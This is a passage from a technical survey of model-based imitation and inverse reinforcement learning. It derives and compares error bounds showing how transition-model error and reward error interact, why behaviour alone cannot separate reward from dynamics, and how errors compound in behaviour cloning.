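The two gaps correspond to different mistakes. In the sticky-gripper example, π̂ looks better than it is, and the error is in states the learner itself visits. If P̂ wrongly predicts that handles break, the planner rejects a good policy. That error is in states π* visits, so a planner that avoids handles will never discover it by running its own policy.

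Recorded transitions cover neither set of states exactly. For this case, *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* gives a second version of the simulation lemma, which uses the model error on the recorded data and adds a term for how much the evaluated policy differs from the policy that collected the data. That term is one justification for pulling a policy towards recorded actions, as CLARE and OffSim do.

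Song and Cai (2026), in *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models*, find the same doubling for worlds made of connected parts, such as software agents and the tools they call. Their bound on planning loss has a factor of two on both the rollout term and the reward term. It covers a finite horizon of H steps and allows errors to grow by a factor ρ at each step. When γρ is above 1, the rollout term grows faster than linearly in H. With γ = 0.99 and ρ = 1.1, lengthening the rollout from 10 steps to 50 multiplies that term by about 130.

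### Imitation without seeing the true reward

An imitation learner has recordings of the expert in the real world, so it does not need the model to predict the expert's return. For any reward R, let D_R be the average return of the recorded demonstrations under R. Let J_R and Ĵ_R be returns under R in the real world and in the model. The difference between expert and learner splits into three parts:

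J_R(expert) − J_R(π) = [J_R(expert) − D_R] + [D_R − Ĵ_R(π)] + [Ĵ_R(π) − J_R(π)]

Now let R be the expert's true reward, which the learner never sees. If R belongs to the learner's class of rewards, each bracketed term has a bound that holds for every reward in the class.

The first bracket is the error from sampling a finite number of demonstrations. The second is the difference that remains between the learner and the demonstrations inside the model. Adversarial imitation tries to reduce this difference for the reward in the class that makes it largest, so if that reward gives a difference of 2, the true reward cannot give more. The third bracket is model error, which is at most 2γR_max ε_P/(1−γ)², where ε_P is averaged over the learner's visits in the real environment. It contains no reward error because both of its returns use the same R.

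This argument doesn't require the learned reward to be close to the true one. A wrong transition model may distort the learned reward, but the bound on the policy's loss still holds as long as the matching is good for the whole class of rewards. A larger class is more likely to contain the true reward, but it also makes the first two brackets harder to keep small, since they must be small for more rewards.

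Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Conservatism*, prove a version for all rewards between −R_max and R_max. They leave out sampling error and use the expert's exact occupancy:

J(expert) − J(π) ≤ 2R_max/(1−γ) · (occupancy mismatch) + 2γR_max ε_P/(1−γ)²

The mismatch is the total variation distance between the expert's occupancy in the real world and the learner's occupancy in the model, each scaled to sum to 1. At γ = 0.99 and R_max = 1, a mismatch of 0.01 lowers the return by at most 2, while an ε_P of 0.01 can lower it by up to 198, as before. The bound multiplies the mismatch by only one factor of 1/(1−γ) because an occupancy already includes the later consequences of every action.

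*Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) presents an algorithm, MB-AIL, that makes the same separation, with one procedure for the reward and another for the model. The total optimisation error of the reward procedure over K rounds grows in proportion to √K, so the average error per round shrinks as 1/√K. More computation therefore reduces the error from unfinished matching but not the model term if the data stay the same.

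### A true reward outside the class

Suppose the expert's true reward includes a penalty of 0.02 per step for moving a full cup quickly, but the learner's features do not record how full the cup is. The best the learner can do is penalize every fast-moving cup by 0.01 per step, which is wrong by 0.01 whether the cup is full or empty.

In general, let ε_R be the distance from the true reward to the nearest reward in the class, measured at the state and action where they differ most. Replacing the true reward with its nearest neighbour changes the expert's return by at most ε_R/(1−γ), and the learner's by at most the same amount. The two changes can go in opposite directions, so misspecification adds up to

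2ε_R/(1−γ)

to the expert's lead. In the cup example this is 0.2 at γ = 0.9 and 2 at γ = 0.99. The three-part split then applies to the neighbour, which is in the class.

*A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (Syed and Schapire, 2007) includes this term in a guarantee for rewards that are weighted sums of features. In each round, the algorithm puts more weight on features where the learner lags behind the expert, then computes a good policy for the new weights. The guarantee has separate terms for policies that are not quite optimal, inaccurate estimates of their feature totals, and demonstrations that end too early. The rest of the error depends on the number of demonstrations and the number of rounds. The guarantee has no term for model error because the main theorem assumes that the transitions are known.

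A learner can also do better than the expert under this guarantee. Syed and Schapire assume that the designer knows the sign of each feature, so that more of a feature is never worse. If a person lifts the cup too low and grips it too hard, a policy that lifts higher and grips more gently is better whatever the true weights are. Their algorithm looks for the policy with the largest lead over the expert under the least favourable weights. This lead is never negative, and it offsets the error terms. If the designer gets a sign wrong, the algorithm may choose a policy that does worse than the expert on that feature.

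The distance ε_R can overstate the loss in return, just as ε_r can, so we can measure it from the shaped version of the true reward closest to the class.

### The theorem behind simultaneous estimation

The guarantee that Wei and colleagues prove for simultaneous estimation starts from how well the learned policy predicts the expert's actions. Their Theorem 3.1 is

|J(π̂) − J(expert)| ≤ ε_π/(1−γ) + γ(C+1)R_max √(2ε_KL)/(1−γ)²

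The policy-fit term contains ε_π, the average of −log π̂(a|s) over the expert's states and actions. The dynamics term contains ε_KL, the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of P̂ from P over the same states and actions. KL divergence also measures how much two distributions differ, and √(2ε_KL) is always at least twice the average total variation distance. The constant C is an upper bound, for every state-action pair, on the density ratio, which is how often the learner visits the pair divided by how often the expert does.

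The factor C + 1 appears because the theorem requires an accurate model on both the expert's states and the learner's. The 1 comes from the expert's states, since Wei and colleagues judge the expert's actions by Q-values computed in the model. Expert recordings contain no direct evidence about the learner's states, so the proof bounds the model's error there by C times its error on the expert's states. If the learner spends 1% of its time striking cups off-centre and the expert spends 0.01%, C is at least 100. If the expert never does it, C is infinite and the theorem gives no bound.

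Chen and colleagues use a similar ratio for an arm knocked off course. Model error during recovery is at most κ times the error in normal operation, where κ is the largest ratio of visit frequency during recovery to visit frequency in normal operation. If normal operation never reaches the recovery states, no finite κ exists, so model error after a knock could be any size even if error on the usual data is low.

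The policy-fit term is not zero even for a perfect copy. If the expert and the learner both choose the handle 73% of the time, ε_π is 0.58, the entropy of that choice. If every state offered such a choice, the term would be 58 at γ = 0.99. Since J includes the entropy of each policy, the KL divergence between the two policies could replace ε_π, and it would be zero for a perfect copy.

A more important limitation is that the returns in the theorem use the learned reward. R_max is the largest learned reward plus the logarithm of the number of actions, and no term measures how far the learned reward is from the true one. The theorem therefore bounds the gap between the learner's and the expert's returns only under the learned reward. If that reward ignores how full the cup is, a learner that spills half the water could still match the expert's return.

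Wei and colleagues infer from the theorem that methods such as SERD, which do not explicitly encourage an accurate model, should not be expected to perform well in general. This does not follow from the theorem alone, because the loss can be small even when its upper limit is high.

### When predictions are only slightly off

Total variation is a poor measure of error for a model that predicts a single next state. If the cup ends up at 10.0 cm and the model predicts 10.1 cm, the two distributions don't overlap, so the total variation is 1, the same as for a prediction on the other side of the room. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures how far the predicted state is from the real one.

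The proofs assume that the transition function f is deterministic and that f, the reward and the policy are Lipschitz, meaning that moving the input by some distance moves the output by at most a constant times that distance. Let L_f, L_r and L_π be their constants. Let ε_dyn be the largest distance between predicted and real next states over all states and actions, and ε_rew the largest reward error.

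Suppose that at step t the predicted state is a distance d from the real one. The policy's actions then differ by at most L_π d, so the real transition function would carry the two states to points at most L_f(1+L_π)d apart. The model's own mistake adds up to ε_dyn. With c = L_f(1+L_π), the distance after t steps is at most

ε_dyn (1 + c + c² + … + cᵗ⁻¹)

Multiplying this by L_r(1+L_π) limits the effect on the reward at step t. Adding the learned reward's own error and summing over all steps with discounting gives

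|true return − predicted return| ≤ ε_rew/(1−γ) + γL_r(1+L_π) ε_dyn / [(1−γ)(1−γc)]

The sum converges only if γc < 1, where c = L_f(1+L_π). The second factor of 1/(1−γ) then becomes 1/(1−γc). With γ = 0.99 and L_f = L_π = 0.5, c is 0.75 and the factor is about 4 instead of 100, because earlier prediction errors shrink at each step. With these values, L_r = 1 and both errors equal to 0.01, the reward term is 1 and the model term is about 5.8. At c = 1, the factor is 1/(1−γ), which is 100.

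Many physical tasks do not meet the condition if the state consists of ordinary positions. A cup on a table stays where it is put, so moving it 1 cm also moves its next position by 1 cm, and L_f is at least 1. At γ = 0.99, L_π must then be below about 0.01, so the policy can hardly react to what it observes. In the proof, every reaction also counts as a possible source of further error, even one that steers the arm back on course. Timor and colleagues suggest learning a state representation with smaller constants, but note that this might increase ε_dyn. They leave the case γc ≥ 1 open.

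| Result | Cost of a wrong reward | Where model error counts | Measure of model error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation lemma, fixed policy | ε_r/(1−γ) | That policy's real visits | Total variation |
| Chen and colleagues | None if the true reward is in the class | The learner's real visits | Total variation |
| Wei and colleagues | Not included; returns use the learned reward | The expert's visits, multiplied by C + 1 | Square root of KL divergence |
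| Timor and colleagues | ε_rew/(1−γ) | The worst state and action | Distance between next states |

Timor and colleagues compared their limit with the actual difference in return in 525 test configurations, each with an environment, a policy and a deliberately perturbed reward and model. The assumptions held everywhere in 150 synthetic configurations. The other 375 were linear control problems with a quadratic reward, which meets the Lipschitz condition only within a bounded region, so the tests stayed within that region.

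The limit held in all 525 cases, as a correct proof implies, but it was usually far above the actual difference. The median ratio of the limit to the actual difference was about 286 in the synthetic problems, 29 in the control problems and 65 in the pooled set. In about two-thirds of the synthetic configurations, the actual difference was below 1% of the limit, while in most of the others it was more than half. In the closest case, the actual difference was 99.95% of the limit.

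### Dividing a budget between transitions and rewards

Timor and colleagues then used their limit to ask how an engineer should divide a budget between recorded transitions and reward samples. A reward sample records a state, an action and its true reward, for example a score from a human judge. They assume that each error falls as a power of the number of samples, ε_dyn ∝ N_dyn^(−α) and ε_rew ∝ N_rew^(−β), and that the samples cost c_dyn and c_rew each. The split that minimises the limit satisfies

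N_dyn/N_rew = (α/β) · [γL_r(1+L_π)/(1−γc)] · (c_rew/c_dyn) · (ε_dyn/ε_rew)

At the best split, spending slightly more on either kind of sample would lower the limit by the same amount. The spending on each kind should therefore be proportional to its exponent times its remaining term in the limit. If the exponents are equal and the model term is three times the reward term, transitions should get three times as much money. The formula does not give the split directly, because ε_dyn and ε_rew on the right-hand side are the errors at the best split and so depend on it.

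To test the power laws, Timor and colleagues built an environment from fixed random neural networks, with 12 numbers for the state and 4 for the action. They trained separate networks to predict transitions and rewards from 2,000 to 200,000 samples, repeating the training 100 times at each of seven sample sizes. The average squared error, which they used in place of the worst-case error, fell with the number of samples N as N^(−0.11) for transitions and N^(−0.96) for rewards. Ten times as much data therefore reduced the transition error by about 22% and the reward error by about 89%.

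They attribute the difference to a reward being one number and a state being twelve, and they caution that its size depends on the dimensions and architectures. Misspecification may also have contributed, because the real transitions pass through a squashing function, tanh, that the learner's transition network lacks at its output, whereas the reward network has the right form. In 30 linear control problems from the same paper, both exponents were close to 1. The ninefold difference is therefore weak evidence that rewards are generally easier to learn than transitions.

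The budget formula worked well with measured sensitivities in place of the Lipschitz constants. These sensitivities measure how much a policy's value changes when the model or reward shifts slightly in the direction of its error. In 18 nonlinear test cases, the predicted ratio of transitions to reward samples was typically within about 6% of the best one. In another 30 cases with linear value functions, the two ratios matched exactly, but the algebra guarantees this. With the Lipschitz constants, the formula recommended too many transitions per reward sample in all 30 control problems, by a median factor of about 1,968. Correcting the transition constant in the model term changed that term by a median factor of only 2.37, so this correction explains little of the excess.

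An engineer could not easily use the accurate version, because measuring the sensitivities requires evaluating the policy under perturbed models. The formula still gives the direction of the effects. If reward samples become easier to collect, or the task depends less on distant rewards, more of the budget should go to reward samples. An imitation learner can collect only demonstrations, not true reward samples, and the formula does not cover that trade-off.

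Timor and colleagues also distinguish random noise in the reward from systematic error. They study REINFORCE, a basic algorithm that makes actions more likely according to the return that followed them. If each reward carries independent noise with mean zero, the average policy update stays correct, and the added variance is inversely proportional to the number of trajectories. Many noisy scores can therefore be better than a few precise ones. Averaging does not remove a systematic error, though the error does no harm if it leaves the comparison between policies unchanged. Errors in an inferred reward are mostly systematic, because a fixed reward function gives the same wrong value every time the arm returns to the same state.

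### Worst-case limits and typical losses

The simulation lemma assumes that every transition error replaces the best possible future with the worst, which is far too severe for many mistakes. If a cup slips but the arm can pick it up again within a few steps, the states before and after the slip have nearly the same value. Suppose the possible next states never differ by more than 2 in predicted value, although returns could range from −100 to 100. The same proof then gives a model term of about 2 at γ = 0.99 and ε_P = 0.01, instead of 198. If the cup breaks when it falls, the larger bound may be more accurate. Two models with the same ε_P can therefore lead to very different losses.

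The limits also don't account for whether an error changes the learner's choice. If a model underestimates the height of every lift by a centimetre, its predicted returns may all be wrong while the ranking of policies stays the same, in which case the resulting policy loses no return. A millimetre error at the edge of the table can matter much more.

For these reasons, comparing the limits for two algorithms does not show which will perform better. An engineer also cannot estimate the typical loss by dividing a limit by 65, because that factor is the median for one collection of small, deterministic problems. In that collection, the actual difference ranged from less than 1% of the limit to almost all of it.

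## Proofs and small tests: why behaviour alone cannot separate reward from dynamics

The limits above treat reward error and model error as separate, but in imitation they are connected because the learner infers the reward by planning in its transition model. A mistake in the model changes the reward that best explains the expert's behaviour, and the changed reward can then hide the mistake.

### A gamble with two explanations

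Suppose an expert repeatedly chooses between a sure prize worth 1 and a gamble that pays either a larger prize or nothing. Each round is a complete task, so there is no discounting. The expert is soft-optimal and takes the gamble 73% of the time. The log-odds are then 1, so the gamble must be worth 1 more than the sure prize:

(chance of winning) × (prize) = 2

A 0.5 chance of a prize of 4 fits the recorded choices, and so does a 0.8 chance of a prize of 2.5, since both have an expected value of 2. They predict the same choices, so recording more choices cannot show which is correct.

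Suppose the true chance of winning is 0.5 and the true reward is 4, but the learner estimates 0.8 and 2.5. Its policy still matches the expert's exactly because the two errors cancel. An engineer then measures the chance and corrects the model to 0.5 without refitting the reward. The gamble now appears worth 1.25, the log-odds of taking it fall to 0.25, and the learner takes it only 56% of the time. The more accurate model therefore lowers the learner's average return from 1.73 to 1.56.

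A change in the environment does more damage. If the chance of winning becomes 0.3, the gamble is worth 1.2 under the true reward, but the learner values it at 0.75. The learner therefore chooses the sure prize, even though the gamble is worth more.

Counting wins would have given the real chance of winning, and if the expert also knows that chance, the prize must be worth 4. But if the expert believes the chance is 0.8, the prize is worth only 2.5 and the expert gambles too often. Recorded transitions show how often the gamble wins, but not how often the expert expected it to win.

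### Any transition model can fit the behaviour

The same ambiguity exists in tasks with many steps. Take any policy π that gives every action some probability, any transition model P̂, and any function V of the state, and define

R̂(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ E_P̂[V(s′)]

Under this reward, Q(s,a) in the model is log π(a|s) + V(s), and the soft-optimal policy is π. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) derives this family of rewards for the real transitions, but the same algebra works for any other transition model. So if the reward can be any function of state and action, every transition model explains the expert's actions equally well.

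The formula also gives the size of the distortion. If V is the expert's true value function, then

R̂(s,a) − R(s,a) = γ ( E_P[V(s′)] − E_P̂[V(s′)] )

With γ = 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, values lie between −10 and 10, ignoring the entropy bonus. A total variation error of 0.01 in the transitions can then shift the inferred reward by up to 0.18 per step. In the simulation lemma, this shift adds a reward term of up to 1.8 to the model term, which is equally large for the same transition error, so the total bound is 3.6. The actual loss is zero, because R̂ and P̂ together reproduce the expert's policy. The lemma adds the two errors, but here they cancel, and they stop cancelling if only one of R̂ and P̂ is replaced.

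Restricting the reward class reduces the ambiguity. If the reward must be a weighted sum of a few features, some transition models will fit the behaviour worse than others. SERD, which uses the expert's actions as evidence about transitions, depends on such restrictions.

### How model error passes into the fitted reward

Errors cancel in this way only if the learner maximises the exact likelihood of the expert's actions. Offline ML-IRL, the two-stage method described earlier, climbs a function L̂ that is easier to compute. Zeng and colleagues prove that it differs from the exact log-likelihood L by a model-error term:

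L(θ) = L̂(θ) + γ/(1−γ) · E_expert[ E_P̂ V_θ(s′) − E_P V_θ(s′) ]

The outer average is over the expert's real visits, and V_θ is the soft value in the learned model.

The gamble shows how much this term can matter. The expert gambles in 73% of rounds and wins half of those gambles, so it wins in about 37% of all rounds. Maximising L̂ means matching that win rate inside the model. If the model puts the chance of winning at 0.8, the learner matches it by gambling in only 46% of rounds, even though the environment has not changed. The prize that produces this policy is about 1.03, whereas maximising L in the same wrong model gives 2.5 and the true prize is 4. Min-max IRL inside a learned model has the same weakness, since it also compares real expert totals with simulated ones.

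Zeng and colleagues bound the omitted term:

|L(θ) − L̂(θ)| ≤ γC_v/(1−γ) · E_expert[ ‖P − P̂‖₁ ]

C_v is a limit on the size of V_θ, and ‖P − P̂‖₁ is twice the total variation distance. Only error on the expert's own states and actions counts, so the transition set does not have to cover the rest of the environment. For tasks with finitely many states, they also work out how much data is enough. To keep the average distance below ε with probability 1 − δ, the total number of transitions, spread so that every pair the expert visits has its share, must be at least

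c² · |Ω| · |Sᴱ| · ln(|Ω|/δ) / ε²

where |Ω| is the number of state-action pairs the expert visits, |Sᴱ| is the number of states the expert visits, and c depends on δ. Halving the error takes four times as much data.

Zeng and colleagues' Theorem 1 then limits how much likelihood the learner loses by maximizing L̂ instead of L. The loss is at most twice the bound above, because L̂ and L can differ both at the reward the learner picks and at the best one. But the theorem compares likelihoods, not rewards, and they compute both likelihoods with the policy that is optimal in P̂ with the penalty included. An error in P̂ outside the expert's states could therefore distort the best-fitting reward without violating the theorem.

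Lindner, Krause and Ramponi (2022), in *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, bound the error in the reward itself. They extend a 2021 result by Alberto Maria Metelli and colleagues to tasks with a fixed number of steps, and they assume that the expert is optimal without the entropy term. A reward makes the expert optimal exactly when it has the form

r(s,a) = V(s) − E_P[V(s′)] − A(s,a), with A(s,a) = 0 for actions the expert takes

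where A is never negative and measures how much worse an action is than the expert's choice. (V, A and r can also depend on the time step.) Now keep V and A, but replace the real transitions with the estimate P̂ and the expert's policy with an estimate π̂. Subtracting one reward from the other gives

|r − r̂| ≤ A(s,a) · |π(a|s) − π̂(a|s)| + Σₛ′ V(s′) · |P(s′|s,a) − P̂(s′|s,a)|

If ten steps remain and no reward exceeds 1, A and V are at most 10. A total variation error of 0.01 in the transitions can then add as much as 0.2 to the reward error, and misjudging the probability of an action by 0.05 can add as much as 0.5.

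The theorem guarantees only that such a nearby reward exists among those consistent with the estimates. An algorithm could choose a different one, such as a reward of zero everywhere, which is always consistent. *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu, 2025) uses the discounted version of the same formula, in which only the term containing V depends on the transitions.

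A reward error may also do no harm. Lindner and colleagues prove that the return lost by optimising r̂ instead of r, when both policies run in the same environment, is at most

Σ (visits of the best policy for r − visits of the best policy for r̂) · (r − r̂)

summed over states, actions and time steps. The proof takes one step: the best policy for r̂ earns at least as much under r̂ as any other, so subtracting r̂ from r cannot make the sum smaller. Reward errors in places that both policies visit equally often, or never, drop out.

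In one example, a person recommends a path to a carrot over a path to a treasure. The person may prefer carrots, or may want the treasure but know that it is very hard to reach. Asking for the recommendation again does not show which is true, so the learner has to explore the paths.

Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Encoding Dynamic Information in Reward Shaping*, express both the reward error and the resulting loss in terms of the model error ε. Their upper bound on the reward error is γ|S|εR_max/(1−γ), where |S| is the number of states. With 1,000 states, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.01 and R_max = 1, the bound is 90, although no true reward exceeds 1. A bound this loose is useful mainly for showing that the part of the reward error that comes from the model goes to zero as the model error does.

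### How small an error can matter

These bounds shrink in proportion to the model error, but a nearly correct model does not guarantee that every reward that fits the behaviour is close to the true one. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove this in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. Their distance between rewards ignores differences that affect no policy's ranking, such as potential shaping and overall scale. It runs from 0 to 1 and is 0 exactly when two rewards rank all policies the same way. They also prove that if the assumed and real transitions differ at all, no guarantee of a distance below 0.5 is possible. A distance of 0.5 is large, corresponding to an angle of 60° between the two standardised rewards.

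To see why, suppose the reward for losing the gamble is unknown too. If the chance of winning is 0.5, a gamble that gives 4 for winning and 0 for losing has an expected reward of 2, and so does one that gives 104 for winning and −100 for losing. An expert who knows the odds would behave the same way under both. If the chance is wrongly estimated at 0.49, the first gamble is worth 1.96, which is still better than the sure prize, but the second is worth −0.04. The error of one percentage point reverses the choice in the second gamble, and with higher stakes a smaller error would be enough to reverse it.

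Lindner and colleagues' bound does not conflict with this, because it shows that at least one reward that fits is good, whereas Skalse and Abate require every reward that fits to be good. They acknowledge that restricting the class of rewards might avoid the problem. For example, if the designer knows that no prize or loss exceeds 5, the high-stakes version is impossible. But the restriction must not exclude the true reward.

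Skalse and Abate prove the same for the discount factor: any error in γ, however small, rules out a guarantee below 0.5. A wrong entropy weight does no harm by their measure, because it only rescales the reward. They also show that two almost identical policies can come from opposite rewards. A soft-optimal expert takes the gamble 50.25% of the time if it is worth 1.01 and 49.75% of the time if it is worth 0.99. Few datasets could distinguish these policies, and choosing the wrong option loses only 0.01, yet the distance between the rewards is 1, the maximum, because it ignores scale. The reversal is serious for someone who wants to know what a person values, which is Skalse and Abate's main concern, but it may hardly matter for imitation.

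Xu and colleagues argue for using a discount factor γ lower than the expert's when there are few demonstrations. A lower γ leaves fewer distinct optimal policies to choose from, so the learner is less likely to overfit. As the learner's γ rises, the overfitting term in their bound on the loss grows and the short-sightedness term shrinks. The bound is loose, since using 0.9 when the expert's γ is 0.99 makes the short-sightedness term 90 when the maximum return is 100. In their experiments on four tasks, however, an intermediate γ gave the policies closest to the expert's, so a distorted reward can come with a better policy.

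### When a cloned policy is enough

If the environment will stay the same, the ambiguity may not matter. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* proves that, with fixed transitions and a fixed γ, log π(a|s) can serve as the reward for comparing any two policies. Every reward that explains a soft-optimal expert in the real environment differs from the true one by

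c(s) − γ E_P[c(s′)]

for some function c of the state. This is potential shaping averaged over the next state, so the difference in value between two policies is correct. An engineer can clone the expert, take the logarithm of the cloned probabilities, and use the result to rank policies that the expert never tried.

However, the clone must be accurate for rare actions. If the expert takes an action 1% of the time and the clone assigns it a probability of 0.1%, the reward for that action is too low by ln 10 ≈ 2.3. The result also requires a soft-optimal expert. For a person with firm habits, log π is still well defined, but it may not reflect what the person wants.

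The argument fails when the transitions change. A shaping term computed from the actual next state cancels in every environment, but log π depends only on the state and the action, so it contains an average over the old environment's next states. In the gamble example, log π is 1 higher for the gamble than for the sure prize, whatever the odds. When the chance of winning is 0.3, the gamble is only 0.2 better, so a soft-optimal policy would gamble 55% of the time, while the clone gambles 73% of the time. When the chance is 0.2, the gamble is worse than the sure prize, but the clone still prefers it.

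For a changed environment, the learner needs the reward itself, and therefore an assumption that selects one reward from the family. A common choice is that some reference action, such as doing nothing, earns a known amount in every state. More generally, the designer can fix the average reward g(s) under some reference policy μ. The paper then recovers the reward in two steps. It estimates log π by classification and solves

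Q(s,a) = log π(a|s) − g(s) + γ E[Q(s′,a′)], with s′ from P and a′ from μ

The reward is Q(s,a), minus its average over μ, plus g(s). If doing nothing has negative reward in some states, such as when a wet cup is slowly slipping, this procedure still returns a single but incorrect reward function.

The transition distribution appears in the equation for Q, so an error in it again causes an error in the reward. In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) study this problem when the demonstrations come from a source environment but the policy has to work in a target environment with different transitions. To first order, the error in the target's Q has three parts: errors in the source transitions, errors in the target transitions, and whatever remains unsolved in the source equation after fitting. Hao and colleagues show that solving both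 environments' equations together removes the third part. The error from the source transitions remains, because better fitting can't correct a wrong model of the source environment. Their experiments use a simulator of sepsis treatment.

### Rewards for states that cannot occur

Besides giving possible states the wrong probabilities, a learned model can generate states that never occur in reality, and then even the true reward function may be of no use. *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (Talvitie, 2018) demonstrates this with a small video game called Shooter, in which a ship at the bottom of the screen moves left and right and fires at three targets. Each shot loses 1 point, hitting a bullseye earns 20, and hitting a target elsewhere earns 10. The model predicts each pixel from a 7-by-5-pixel patch of the previous image. The patch is too small to include both the top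 of a target and the bullet beneath it, so the model draws malformed explosions.

The rules of the game don't specify a value for a malformed explosion. A reward function that checks for correct explosions returns 0, so a planner using it assigns no value to hitting targets. The best value for planning is 20 if the real bullet would have hit the bullseye, but that answer depends on the particular flaws of this model.

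Talvitie turns the idea into a bound. Imagine running the same actions in the game and in the model. After t steps, the game is in state s and the model in state z. The average error in the predicted value over T steps is then at most

Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ · E| R(s,a) − R̂(z,a) |

The bound has no term for model error. Even if every image from the model is wrong, planning works as long as each one gets the same reward as the real image at that step. Talvitie also proves that this bound is never larger than the usual sum of a reward term and a model term. The proofs require a deterministic environment and simulated action sequences chosen without looking at the state, for instance at random.

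Talvitie compared three reward functions: the exact rules, a function trained on real images, and a function trained on the transition model's images with the real game's rewards as labels. He combined each with two ways of training the transition model. DAgger-MC trains it on real images only, while Hallucinated DAgger-MC trains it to predict the next real image from its own earlier predictions, so that errors do not build up. At every move, the planner simulated 50 random sequences of 20 steps for each action. Talvitie scored the policies in episodes of 30 moves with γ = 0.9 and averaged the scores over 50 trials.

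| Version of the game | Exact rules as reward | Reward trained on real images | Reward trained on the model's images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger patch, accurate model possible | Slightly below DAgger-MC | Better than the exact rules | About equal to DAgger-MC |
| Bullseyes move in a way the model cannot track | Worst of the three | Better than the exact rules | Best of the three |
| Patch too small for explosions | Fails | Poor | About equal to planning with a perfect model |

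The table gives the results for Hallucinated DAgger-MC. DAgger-MC did about as well as a perfect model in the first version and failed in the other two. It did beat random play with moving bullseyes when it used the third reward function.

In the last row, the transition model is equally flawed in all three columns, so the reward function alone accounts for the difference between failure and near-perfect play. This is strong evidence that accuracy on real states is the wrong way to judge a reward function when the policy is trained inside a flawed model. But the evidence comes from one simple game, and Talvitie's learner received the true reward at every step. An imitation learner does not receive the true reward, so it can only fit a reward function that makes its simulated behaviour resemble the expert's. That reward function is also specific to the model, as in the gamble.

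### Information that separates reward from dynamics

An outside fact can rule out one of the two explanations of the gamble. Each possibility below relies on some further assumption.

| Added information | What it settles | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded outcomes of the gamble | The real chance is 0.5 | Nothing about the expert, so the prize stays unknown |
| Recorded outcomes from an expert who knows the odds | The prize is 4 | The expert's beliefs are correct |
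| Choices at two known chances, 0.5 and 0.3 | Winning is worth 4 and losing 0 | The expert knows both chances, and the prizes stay the same |
| Choices in a practice gamble with a known prize | The chance the expert believes in | The belief carries over to other gambles |

The third row excludes the high-stakes version of the gamble. If the expert gambles 73% of the time when the chance is 0.5 and 55% of the time when it is 0.3, the two equations have only one solution. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) credits Haoyang Cao and colleagues with showing in 2021 that several environments can reduce the ambiguity in general.

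Two other papers cover imperfect experts. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) considers K experts who share a reward but act under different transitions. If each expert's return can differ from the optimum by up to ε_mis, measured over the whole reward class, the guaranteed error bound grows by 2Kε_mis, and more samples do not reduce this added term. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that if some reward near the true one explains the expert, the learned reward transfers as well as the expert's own behaviour would, apart from the usual estimation error.

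Learning the expert's decision rule from the same choices does not solve the problem. In 2018, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that a learner that prefers simple explanations and fits both a reward and a decision rule to one set of behaviour always has degenerate solutions available. For example, maximising a reward produces exactly the same behaviour as minimising its negative.

### Inferring what people believe about a game

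The last row of the table describes the approach in *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018). Suppose the expert in the gamble practises with a prize known to be 4 and gambles 90% of the time. The log-odds are about 2.2, so the expert must believe the chance of winning is 0.8. If the expert then gambles 73% of the time for an unknown prize, that prize is 2.5.

Reddy and colleagues apply this reasoning to tasks with many steps. They assume a person is soft-optimal for a known reward in an imagined world with transitions T. Their method adjusts T, together with a Q function for each practice task, to make the recorded actions as probable as possible. A penalty keeps every Q function consistent with its task's reward and with T. All the tasks must share one T because, with a single task, a T in which every action leads straight to the goal would explain any behaviour.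 As a further safeguard, the method can restrict T to next states that some action could really produce.

In simulated grid worlds where the experimenters had set the users' false beliefs, the method recovered those beliefs, and more practice tasks made the estimates more accurate. Ordinary IRL, which assumes that users understand the world correctly, inferred the wrong rewards from their behaviour, but it recovered accurate rewards when it used the estimated beliefs. A variant of SERD that estimated rewards and beliefs together did better than chance but much worse than the two-step method, which estimated beliefs first and then rewards. This fits the proofs, since the variant had no known rewards to help it separate the two.

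Twelve people played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player uses three thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Each of the nine possible landing sites served as a task with a known reward. The method used each person's unassisted play to estimate the game physics under which that person's actions would have made the most sense. The estimated game ran more slowly than the real one, which matches the players' tendency to act as though gravity were weaker than it was and to hit the ground.

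Reddy and colleagues used the estimate to help the players. When a player pressed a key, the program worked out where the player expected the craft to go and chose the action whose real effect came closest to that. Players had significantly more successful landings and significantly fewer crashes. Their actions per minute rose from 18 to 84, while the craft's average speed fell by 30%. On a scale from 1 to 7, agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25, and agreement with "I landed between the flags" rose from 1.92 to 4.00.

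The improvement shows that the estimated physics were useful, but it is weaker evidence that the players believed in them. Someone who understands gravity perfectly but reacts slowly would also play as though the game were slower, and the method has no separate term for reaction time. A slower craft is also easier to land, whatever the player believes. The simulations avoid this problem because the experimenters knew the true beliefs. The method estimated at most seven physical parameters in its continuous tasks, and Reddy and colleagues expect larger models to need stronger constraints. A neural network that predicts every joint of a robot arm has far more parameters, which can fit the same actions in many more ways.

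## Proofs: what behaviour cloning guarantees and where it fails

Behaviour cloning does not plan, so errors in a reward or transition model cannot affect it. It can only err by choosing wrong actions, and the proofs concern how much those actions reduce the return, which is the undiscounted sum of rewards over a horizon of T steps.

### How one mistake can cost the rest of the episode

Suppose the arm has to hold a cup for 100 steps and earns a reward of 1 for each step. In states that the expert visits, the clone picks a wrong action with probability 0.001 per step. If any mistake drops and breaks the cup, a mistake at step t loses all the reward from t onwards. The first mistake comes at step t with probability 0.001 × 0.999ᵗ⁻¹, so the average loss over the 100 steps is about 4.9. If the arm can instead catch the cup at once, each mistake loses one step of reward, and the average loss is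 0.1.

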